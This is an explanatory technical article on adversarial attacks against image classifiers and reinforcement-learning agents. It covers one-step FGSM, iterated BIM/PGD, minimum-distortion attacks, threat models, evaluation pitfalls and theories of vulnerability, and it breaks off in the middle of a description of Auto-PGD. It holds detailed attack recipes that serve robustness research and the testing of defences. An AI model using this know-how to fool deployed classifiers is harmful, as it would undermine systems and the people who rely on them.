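# One-step, iterated and optimisation-based adversarial attacks, on image classifiers and on agents that act over time

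## What is an adversarial example, and what problem does the attacker solve?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a label such as "dog" or "washer" to a picture. The attacker adds a small change, called the perturbation, to a picture that the classifier labels correctly. The altered picture usually looks the same to a person, but the classifier gives it a different label.

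Random noise is a poor way to get this effect. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared it with perturbations computed for the particular network under attack, using handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Computed perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

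An attacker can compute such a perturbation in one step (the fast gradient sign method), in many small steps (the basic iterative method), or by searching for the smallest change that works (minimum-distortion attacks). These methods differ in how much computation they need and how strong they are. All of them need only a model that turns an input into an output, so they also apply to agents, which choose one action after another.

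### History

Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli's survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces them to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few well-chosen words. Some hoped that classifiers with more complicated decision rules would resist such attacks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli attribute this to the attack, which suited linear classifiers but was too simple for nonlinear ones. The same year, Šrndić and Laskov worked with Biggio, Corona and colleagues on *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), which used gradients to defeat nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks.

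In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks for image recognition and named adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced the computation to a single gradient. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the many-step version, and *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) studied both versions on a large dataset. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reworked the search for the smallest change.

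Attacks on agents followed in 2017. In January, Behzadan and Munir's *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* showed that adversarial examples work on deep Q-networks, which play games by estimating the value of each possible action. In February, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, by Huang, Papernot and colleagues, applied existing attack methods to trained policies, the functions that agents use to turn observations into actions, and found a significant drop in performance on every task. At the end of the year, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* distinguished such attacks on trained agents from attacks that disturb an agent while it is still learning. Behzadan and Munir had also tried the second kind.

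### The classifier, its loss and its gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class probabilities. A greyscale image is a list of brightness values, one per pixel, while a colour image has three values per pixel. The network turns these values into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the outputs are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest output.

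Much of the research uses the same three datasets. MNIST holds handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels in 10 classes, CIFAR-10 holds small colour images in 10 classes, and ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that is a common target of attacks, takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers per image.

The loss is a single number that is high when the output is far from the stated label. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss. For an image x and a label y it is

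J(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to y. If the correct label gets a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gets 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

This loss depends on both the image and the network's weights, the millions of numbers set during training. Training holds the images fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how the loss changes as each weight rises slightly. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image. This input gradient has one entry for every pixel value, positive where a slightly higher value raises the loss and negative where it lowers it. Moving each pixel value slightly in the direction of its entry's sign raises the loss and lowers the probability of the correct label.

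Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out derivatives layer by layer, computes either gradient, so an attacker gets all 268,203 entries of the input gradient for Inception v3 from one backward pass. But the input gradient describes the loss only near the image where the attacker computed it. Further away the slope may be different, which explains much of the difference in performance between attacks that use little computation and attacks that use more.

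### Measuring a perturbation

Two measures of a perturbation's size are common. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

In an image of three pixels, the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) has a max norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of √0.03, or about 0.17. The perturbation (0, 0.15, 0) has a max norm and an L2 norm of 0.15. So the first is smaller by the max norm but larger by the L2 norm. Changing each of n values by ε gives a max norm of ε and an L2 norm of ε√n, so the gap between the two norms widens with more pixels. For an Inception v3 input, √n is about 518.

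Goodfellow and colleagues chose the max norm because digital images often store 8 bits per pixel value, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A sensible classifier should therefore not react if every pixel changes by less than that. Neither norm matches human vision very well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call limits of this type "highly limited" as a picture of real attackers. They still defend using them because a model that fails under such limits will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions, although passing does not prove that a model is safe.

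Papers measure the size of a perturbation in different units. Kurakin and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 255, so their ε = 16 is about 0.063 on the 0–1 scale of Carlini and Wagner. Szegedy and colleagues divide the L2 norm by √n, where n is the number of pixels, to get a per-pixel average. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and √784 = 28, so their figure of 0.058 for one small MNIST network is an L2 norm of about 1.6.

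### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model describes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The limit on the size of the perturbation falls under capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the label. When Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack on MNIST, the average perturbation length was 1.36 for the easiest wrong label, 1.76 for one picked at random and 2.60 for the hardest. Older security papers use "targeted" to mean an attack on particular users or samples. Biggio and Roli keep that meaning and call an attack that aims at a chosen label "error-specific".

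A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute input gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, but may be able to query the model and see the probabilities or only the predicted label. Such an attacker can train a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 PDF files, and their basic attack succeeded only slightly less often than one by an attacker with full knowledge.

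Carlini and colleagues advise testing defences against white-box attackers. Their argument comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less, but the converse does not hold.

### Two different problems

The methods divide according to what the attacker holds fixed. One-step and iterated attacks start from a budget ε, the largest change allowed, and do as much damage as they can within it. For an image x with correct label y, they look for the perturbation δ that solves the fixed-budget problem:

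maximise J(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖∞ is the max norm and x + δ must still be a valid image. The targeted version minimises J(x + δ, t) for a chosen wrong label t.

Szegedy and colleagues, and later Carlini and Wagner, fix the outcome and let the size vary. With C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x, theirs is the minimum-distortion problem:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to C(x + δ) = t,

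again with x + δ a valid image.

A fixed-budget attack always returns an image, but the image may not fool the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues call every output of their methods an "adversarial image", though they warn that none of the methods guarantees a misclassification. A minimum-distortion attack either returns an image that fools the classifier or reports failure, and its perturbation can be of any size.

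Researchers disagree about which problem an attacker would want to solve. Biggio and colleagues argued for the fixed budget. A defender can easily stop an input that only just crosses the boundary between two labels by shifting the threshold slightly, so an attacker does better to use the whole budget and get a confident error. Biggio and Roli go further and call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. In their view, the smallest perturbations show how sensitive a model is, but a security test has to measure how far performance can fall when the attacker may change the input by up to ε. This argument is persuasive for spam and malware, where no one requires the change to be invisible. It is less persuasive when the aim is to find how close the nearest error lies to an ordinary photograph.

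Neither problem has a practical exact solution for a deep network of realistic size. The loss is not convex, so a search can stop at a point that no small move improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. Every attack is therefore an approximation, and a poor one makes the model look more robust than it is, because it finds too few errors within the budget or overestimates the distance to the nearest error.

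### Success rates and distances

The natural score for a fixed-budget attack is its success rate, the share of images it fools at a stated ε, though many papers report the model's remaining accuracy instead. The success rate is of little use for a minimum-distortion attack with no limit on size because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, it should always be 100%, since the attacker could replace the picture with one of another class. The useful measure for these attacks is the mean or median distortion, the literature's term for the size of the perturbation.

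Mean distortion can rank attacks wrongly when an attack fails on some images and the mean covers only its successes. Suppose attack A fools five images with perturbations of size 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, while attack B needs 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the first four and fails on the fifth. A is better on every image, but its mean distortion is 10 and B's is 3.5. Success rate at a fixed budget of 4 ranks them correctly, with A at 80% and B at 60%.

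Carlini and Wagner's results contain such a case. They tried several formulas for the quantity that the search should reduce, on 1,000 MNIST instances. With random target labels, a formula that used the softmax probabilities succeeded on 44% of instances, with a mean L2 distortion of 3.22. The same formula applied to the logits succeeded on 100%, with a mean of 3.47. For the hardest target labels, the success rates were 18% and 100%, and the means were 2.93 and 6.03. The softmax version had lower means because it solved only the easy cases.

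Success rates can also mislead, because studies measure them differently. For the untargeted one-step attack on Inception v3, using ImageNet images, Kurakin and colleagues report an error rate of 63–69% at budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale, while Carlini and Wagner report 100% success. For each figure, Kurakin and colleagues applied the same budget to every image, and their error rate includes the roughly 22% of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Carlini and Wagner started from correctly classified images, tried many budgets on each, and counted a success if any of them worked. When they aimed the same attack at random labels, it succeeded 2% of the time.

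A curve of success rate against budget avoids most of this. A minimum-distortion attack gives the whole curve in one run, because the success rate at ε is the share of images whose perturbation is no larger than ε. A fixed-budget attack gives one point per run, but searching over ε for each image gives an estimate of the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, used a binary search over ε with the iterated attack.

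Such a curve applies to only one norm, and some papers use different measures for different norms. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports the model's accuracy for max-norm attacks and the median perturbation size for L2 attacks in the same table. A lower number means a stronger attack in both cases, but accuracy is a percentage of images and perturbation size is a length.

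## How does the one-step attack work?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient, then moves every pixel up or down by the full budget, depending on the gradient's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it from a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds the results.

### The best change to a linear score

Let the score be w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and suppose that an attacker wants to raise it. A perturbation δ changes the score by

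w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Under a max-norm budget ε, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other entries are, so the attacker can treat each pixel separately. A pixel with a positive weight should rise by ε and a pixel with a negative weight should fall by ε. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε sign(w),

where sign(w) has +1 for each positive weight, −1 for each negative weight and 0 for each weight of zero. Each pixel adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. If m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, the total rise is εmn.

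With weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the score rises by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. Images have far more than three inputs, so even a tiny ε can change the score a lot. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single brightness level in an 8-bit image, the score rises by about 0.03 over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and by about 10.5 over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input. In logistic regression, which converts a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a rise from −5 to 5.5 would increase the probability from 0.7% to 99.6%.

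Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because its contributions to the score mostly cancel. If every pixel moves by ε in a random direction and all weights have size m, the average change in the score is zero and the standard deviation is εm√n. For the larger image, that standard deviation is about 0.02, while the attack changes the score by 10.5.

### From a linear score to a network

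The loss of a deep network is not linear in the image, but a linear function approximates it for small changes:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ, where g = ∇ₓJ(x, y) is the input gradient.

The attacker cannot change J(x, y), so the task is to maximise g·δ. This is the same problem as before, with g in place of w. The solution is δ = ε sign(g), which gives the adversarial example

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

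The attacker gets the input gradient from one backward pass, keeps only the signs, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the image. The attacker then clips any pixel values outside the valid range.

A pixel whose gradient entry is 0.001 moves as far as one whose entry is 10. This makes sense under the max norm, which limits each pixel's change separately. An L2 limit applies to all pixels together, and the best perturbation is then ε g/‖g‖₂, which moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry.

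### When is the method exact?

For logistic regression with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Write the label y as +1 or −1 and let b be a constant. The loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))).

This function is nonlinear, but it depends on the image only through the score, and it always rises when y(w·x + b) falls. The perturbation that lowers y(w·x + b) most is −εy sign(w), and the gradient has the same signs at every image. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the attack succeeds on a correctly classified image exactly when y(w·x + b) is less than εmn.

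This guarantee does not hold for softmax regression with more than two classes. Each class has its own weight vector, and the gradient combines these vectors according to the predicted probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the image, so the signs of the gradient's components can change as the image changes. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all the classes.

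For a deep network, the method assumes that the signs of the gradient's entries at the original image stay the same throughout the budget. If they do, the full step is the best one, even if the entries change in size. If the loss curves enough to reverse some signs, the attack moves those pixels too far or in the wrong direction, and an attacker who recomputes the gradient along the way can do better.

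Goodfellow and colleagues expected the assumption to be a good one because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for all others. Even with sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped curve, designers try to stay in the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight.

### Targeted attacks and predicted labels

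To aim at a chosen wrong label t, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y:

x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

Kurakin and colleagues set the target t to either a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability. Targeting the least likely class cut Inception v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 78.4% to 30.8% at a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale. Raising the budget to 16 lowered accuracy only to 29.5%, whereas an eightfold increase would do far more damage to a truly linear model. These figures count every wrong label as an error. The attack seldom produces the target label. Carlini and Wagner reported a 2% success rate with random targets.

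The untargeted formula needs the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the model's predicted label instead when testing a defence, because a model trained on one-step examples can learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation. The two labels, and therefore the perturbations, differ only if the model misclassifies the original image. In that case, the predicted-label version moves the image away from a wrong label and may accidentally cause the model to classify it correctly.

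### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the method on a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They then attacked several other classifiers, including maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
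|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% (on mistakes) |

An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the changes to the digits are easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that each MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not directly comparable with budgets on the 0–1 scale. On an ImageNet photograph, an invisible perturbation with ε = 0.007 changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a large network of the time.

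Unlike the others, the RBF network has units that respond only to inputs close to a stored point. It still made many errors, but with almost no confidence, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on unaltered digits. Two other ideas for resisting the attack failed. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member. A generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, had an error rate of 97.5%.

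### Rare pockets or broad regions?

Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find. They suggested that these inputs might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every test image, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that labels real numbers as positive or negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so random testing would almost certainly reveal no errors, even though every number has misclassified neighbours arbitrarily close to it. They point out that the analogy does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues connected the pockets with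 the strong nonlinearity of deep networks, but they also found adversarial examples for linear softmax classifiers.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Many tiny changes add up to a large one, as in the sum εmn, and any perturbation that points roughly along the gradient will work if it is large enough. If so, adversarial examples should fill broad regions of input space. To test this, they varied ε along the FGSM direction for an MNIST digit and plotted the network's logits. The logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε.

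Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear explanation to account for transfer. If networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, they should make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example made on the maxout network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. This supports a shared linear component, although Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain every transferred error. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds evidence from larger networks. Transfer improved when ReLU units were removed from the later layers of the model used to make the examples, and the paper calls the hypothesis "partially verified".

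Recent measurements contradict the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images for the nearest decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between these as well. The boundaries were curved, so a network doesn't have to be linear to have broad adversarial regions. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter.

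### Does the number of pixels matter?

Tanay and Griffin object that the sum εmn should be compared with the original score w·x, which also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The perturbation's relative effect then stays constant. They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier on each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

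They also built a problem that a linear classifier solves without having adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker can change the label only by visibly brightening or darkening the right half. High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough by themselves to produce adversarial examples.

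The objection does not apply to every model, because the original score need not grow as fast as n. Enlarging a digit mostly duplicates information, so the new terms in w·x reinforce the old ones. But if the weights are random, the terms have mixed signs and largely cancel, so the score grows only as √n, while the attack still shifts all n terms in the same direction. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard networks before training, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which replaces mn in the formula, grows as √n. At that rate, going from an MNIST digit to an Inception v3 input multiplies the effect of a fixed ε by about 18, whereas weights of constant size would multiply it by 342.

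For trained networks, the evidence is experimental. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but kept the content the same. Across a range of architectures, higher resolution reduced the distortion needed for a given success rate. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of image data or the design of the networks.

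### Are networks linear enough?

The linear explanation has been proved for some networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, considered inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input values. The output and gradient of such a network are typically around 1 in size, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. One step of roughly constant length along the gradient therefore reverses the sign of the output, and this step is only about 1/√d as long as the input. Their proof excludes networks whose width grows exponentially with d. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed that restriction and extended the result to more layers. They needed the network to be nearly linear only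 along the gradient, not everywhere around the input. Both proofs apply to networks before training, and both use the gradient itself instead of its sign.

Trained networks look less linear. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is exactly linear within each one. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) calculated every piece on the straight line from an image to its FGSM example. The linear approximation would be exact if both images lay in the same piece, but the line crossed many pieces. For normally trained networks in one comparison, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. On average, the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%.

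Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that they have falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation. They have ruled out the strict version, in which one linear piece contains both images. But FGSM can succeed even when the images lie in different pieces, because the loss can keep rising along the attack's direction while the gradient as a whole changes a great deal. This is close to the weaker condition that Montanari and Wu used.

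### Other explanations

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between classes can lie very close to the data. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction of little variation barely affects accuracy on ordinary images, but it can bring the boundary so close to them that a small perturbation crosses it. In their experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced this effect.

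In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) instead attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they showed only that changing robustness changed superposition.

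Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class by the same measure. A set this large comes close to almost any image, so a small perturbation can move the image into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. Salvatore and colleagues say there is still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist, and argue that the linear explanation has trouble accounting for why iterated attacks are stronger, since further steps would gain nothing on a truly linear model.

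## How does the iterated attack of Kurakin et al. work?

The basic iterative method, also called BIM or I-FGSM, takes many small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign instead of one large one, and recomputes the gradient after each step. The linear approximation behind the one-step attack then has to hold only over a single small step, because the attacker can correct the direction as the gradient changes.

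### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α smaller than ε, and a number of steps. Kurakin and colleagues define the method for pixel values from 0 to 255:

1. Start at the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image xₙ.
3. Move every pixel value up or down by α, depending on the gradient's sign.
4. Clip each value so that it lies within ε of the original value and between 0 and 255.
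5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

In one line, this is

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ + α sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y))}.

For a pixel with original value v and new value v′, the clipping function gives

min(255, v + ε, max(0, v − ε, v′)).

Each step computes the gradient at the current image, then clips the updated image to stay within the budget around the original. Because the attacker clips after every step instead of once at the end, they only compute gradients at images within the budget. Clipping at every step also prevents a pixel from overshooting so far that later steps have to bring it back.

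Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. This gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. Above 16, ε + 4 is smaller, so ε = 32 gets 36 steps. They chose the formula heuristically, to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the amount of computation manageable. Each step requires a new gradient, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times as much computation as the one-step attack.

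### Following single pixels

The table follows four pixels through an attack with ε = 4, α = 1 and 5 steps.

| Original value | Gradient signs | Value after each step | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +, +, +, −, + | 101, 102, 103, 102, 103 | 104 |
| 100 | +, +, +, +, + | 101, 102, 103, 104, 104 | 104 |
| 253 | +, +, +, +, + | 254, 255, 255, 255, 255 | 255 |
| 100 | +, −, −, −, − | 101, 100, 99, 98, 97 | 104 |

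The pixel in the top row ends at 103, one level short of the limit. Its single downward step leaves it two levels lower than an upward step would have, and the attack takes only one more step than it needs to reach the limit. In the next row, the last step would take the pixel to 105, so clipping returns it to 104. The pixel that starts at 253 stops at 255, the highest valid value. In the bottom row, the sign of the gradient changes after the first step. The iterated attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so it lowers the pixel to 97, while the one-step attack uses only the first gradient and leaves the pixel at 104.

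Some secondary sources, including the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024), print the update with ε in place of α. That formula describes a different attack. Its first step is the whole one-step attack, and afterwards a pixel that starts at 100 can only be at 96, 100 or 104. With the signs in the top row of the table, its values would be 104, 104, 104, 100 and 104. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, prints the formula correctly and states that α must be between 0 and ε.

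### Aiming at the least likely class

The basic method is untargeted. Kurakin and colleagues considered this good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose classes are clearly different. But many ImageNet classes are similar, so the attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows why this happens. If zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability, then

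∇ₓJ(x, y) = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ,

where the sum covers all the wrong classes. Raising the loss therefore lowers the correct logit and raises each wrong logit in proportion to its current probability. Suppose that a network gives a picture of a husky a probability of 0.7 for "husky", 0.25 for "malamute" and 0.00001 for "airliner". The weights on the three logits are then −0.3, 0.25 and 0.00001, so the attack pushes towards "malamute" and almost ignores "airliner".

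To get more interesting mistakes, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the iterative least-likely-class method. It turns the one-step attack aimed at the least likely class into an iterated one, with the target t chosen from the original image:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ − α sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, t))}.

The target stays the same throughout, and the step size and number of steps match the basic method. With "airliner" as the target, the weights in the example become 0.99999 for "airliner", −0.7 for "husky" and −0.25 for "malamute", so almost all of the push is towards the target and away from the two dogs. Despite its harder goal, this version causes more misclassifications of any kind on ImageNet than the basic method.

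### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that the iterated attack is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then replaces any point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it, which is called projection. Under a max-norm budget, the projection is the clipping that Kurakin and colleagues used. The attack raises the loss, but it still counts as descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

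This view extends the attack to other sets of allowed perturbations. Under an L2 budget, the attacker steps along g/‖g‖₂, as in the one-step version. If the total perturbation is then longer than ε, the attacker scales it down to length ε. For example, with ε = 2, the perturbation (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (1.2, 1.6).

Mądry and colleagues also started each run from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. They could then repeat the attack from many starting points and keep the most damaging result. Carlini and colleagues call the basic iterative method and PGD nearly identical apart from the random start, and advise testers not to treat them as two different attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library of attacks and defences that implements the basic method as max-norm PGD without a random start.

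The formula that Mądry and colleagues print also has a slip, because it takes the gradient at the original image x instead of the current image. An attack that followed the formula literally would use the same signs at every step and, with enough steps, would produce the one-step example.

A random start helps when the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss further away. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tramèr and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 network that was adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples. One random step followed by one gradient step fooled this network more often than two steps of the basic iterative method, although it required one fewer gradient computation.

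Running the attack from many starting points also gives some idea of whether it has found the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, points where no small change raises the loss. These maxima were about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find maxima with much higher loss, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks.

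### Step size, number of steps and restarts

Whether the conjecture holds depends on the network. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) examined defences that penalise large logits, called logit squeezing, or make logits similar for pairs of images. These defences gave the loss many local maxima, and for some images only a few of 10,000 random starts led to an adversarial example. The table shows the accuracy of three MNIST networks under attack at ε = 76.5 on the 0–255 scale.

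| Network | Step 2.55, 40 steps, 1 start | Step 50, 200 steps, 1 start | Step 50, 200 steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses the MNIST settings of Mądry and colleagues, which they write as 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. A tester who used only these settings would have overestimated the robustness of logit squeezing.

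The step size times the number of steps must be at least ε, or no pixel can get from its original value to the edge of the budget. After a random start, a pixel may have to cross the whole allowed range, which is 2ε wide. The MNIST settings allow a pixel to move 102 levels in total, but the range is 153 levels wide, so a pixel that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 with ε = 8, which gives a range of 16 levels. Seven steps can move a pixel 14 levels, and the 20 steps of their strongest attack can move it 40.

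Very large steps can also stop the attack from trying intermediate pixel values. If α is 2ε, every step sends each pixel to one edge of its range or the other. Small steps allow finer adjustments but take longer and may settle on a nearby local maximum. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) drew the step size at random and reported better results than ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation.

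Carlini and colleagues say that the number of steps needed is roughly proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size. With a max-norm budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, although some defences have required a million. They recommend using at least 10 random starts and checking whether doubling the number of steps raises the success rate. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses a typical recent setup of 20 steps of 0.25ε from each of three random starts, and counts the attack on an image as successful if any run fools the classifier.

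The doubling check can miss a poor choice of step size. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps with several fixed step sizes. In most runs the loss soon stopped rising, but at a lower level than better-chosen step sizes could reach, so more steps of the same size would not have revealed the problem.

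### Auto-PGD's step size

Croce and Hein's alternative, Auto-PGD, sets the step size automatically, so the tester chooses only the total number of steps. It starts with large steps to explore the whole allowed range and shortens them when progress slows.

The first step size is 2ε. Auto-PGD reviews it at fixed checkpoints, which come closer together as the attack goes on. In a run of 100 steps they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size halves at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

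- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

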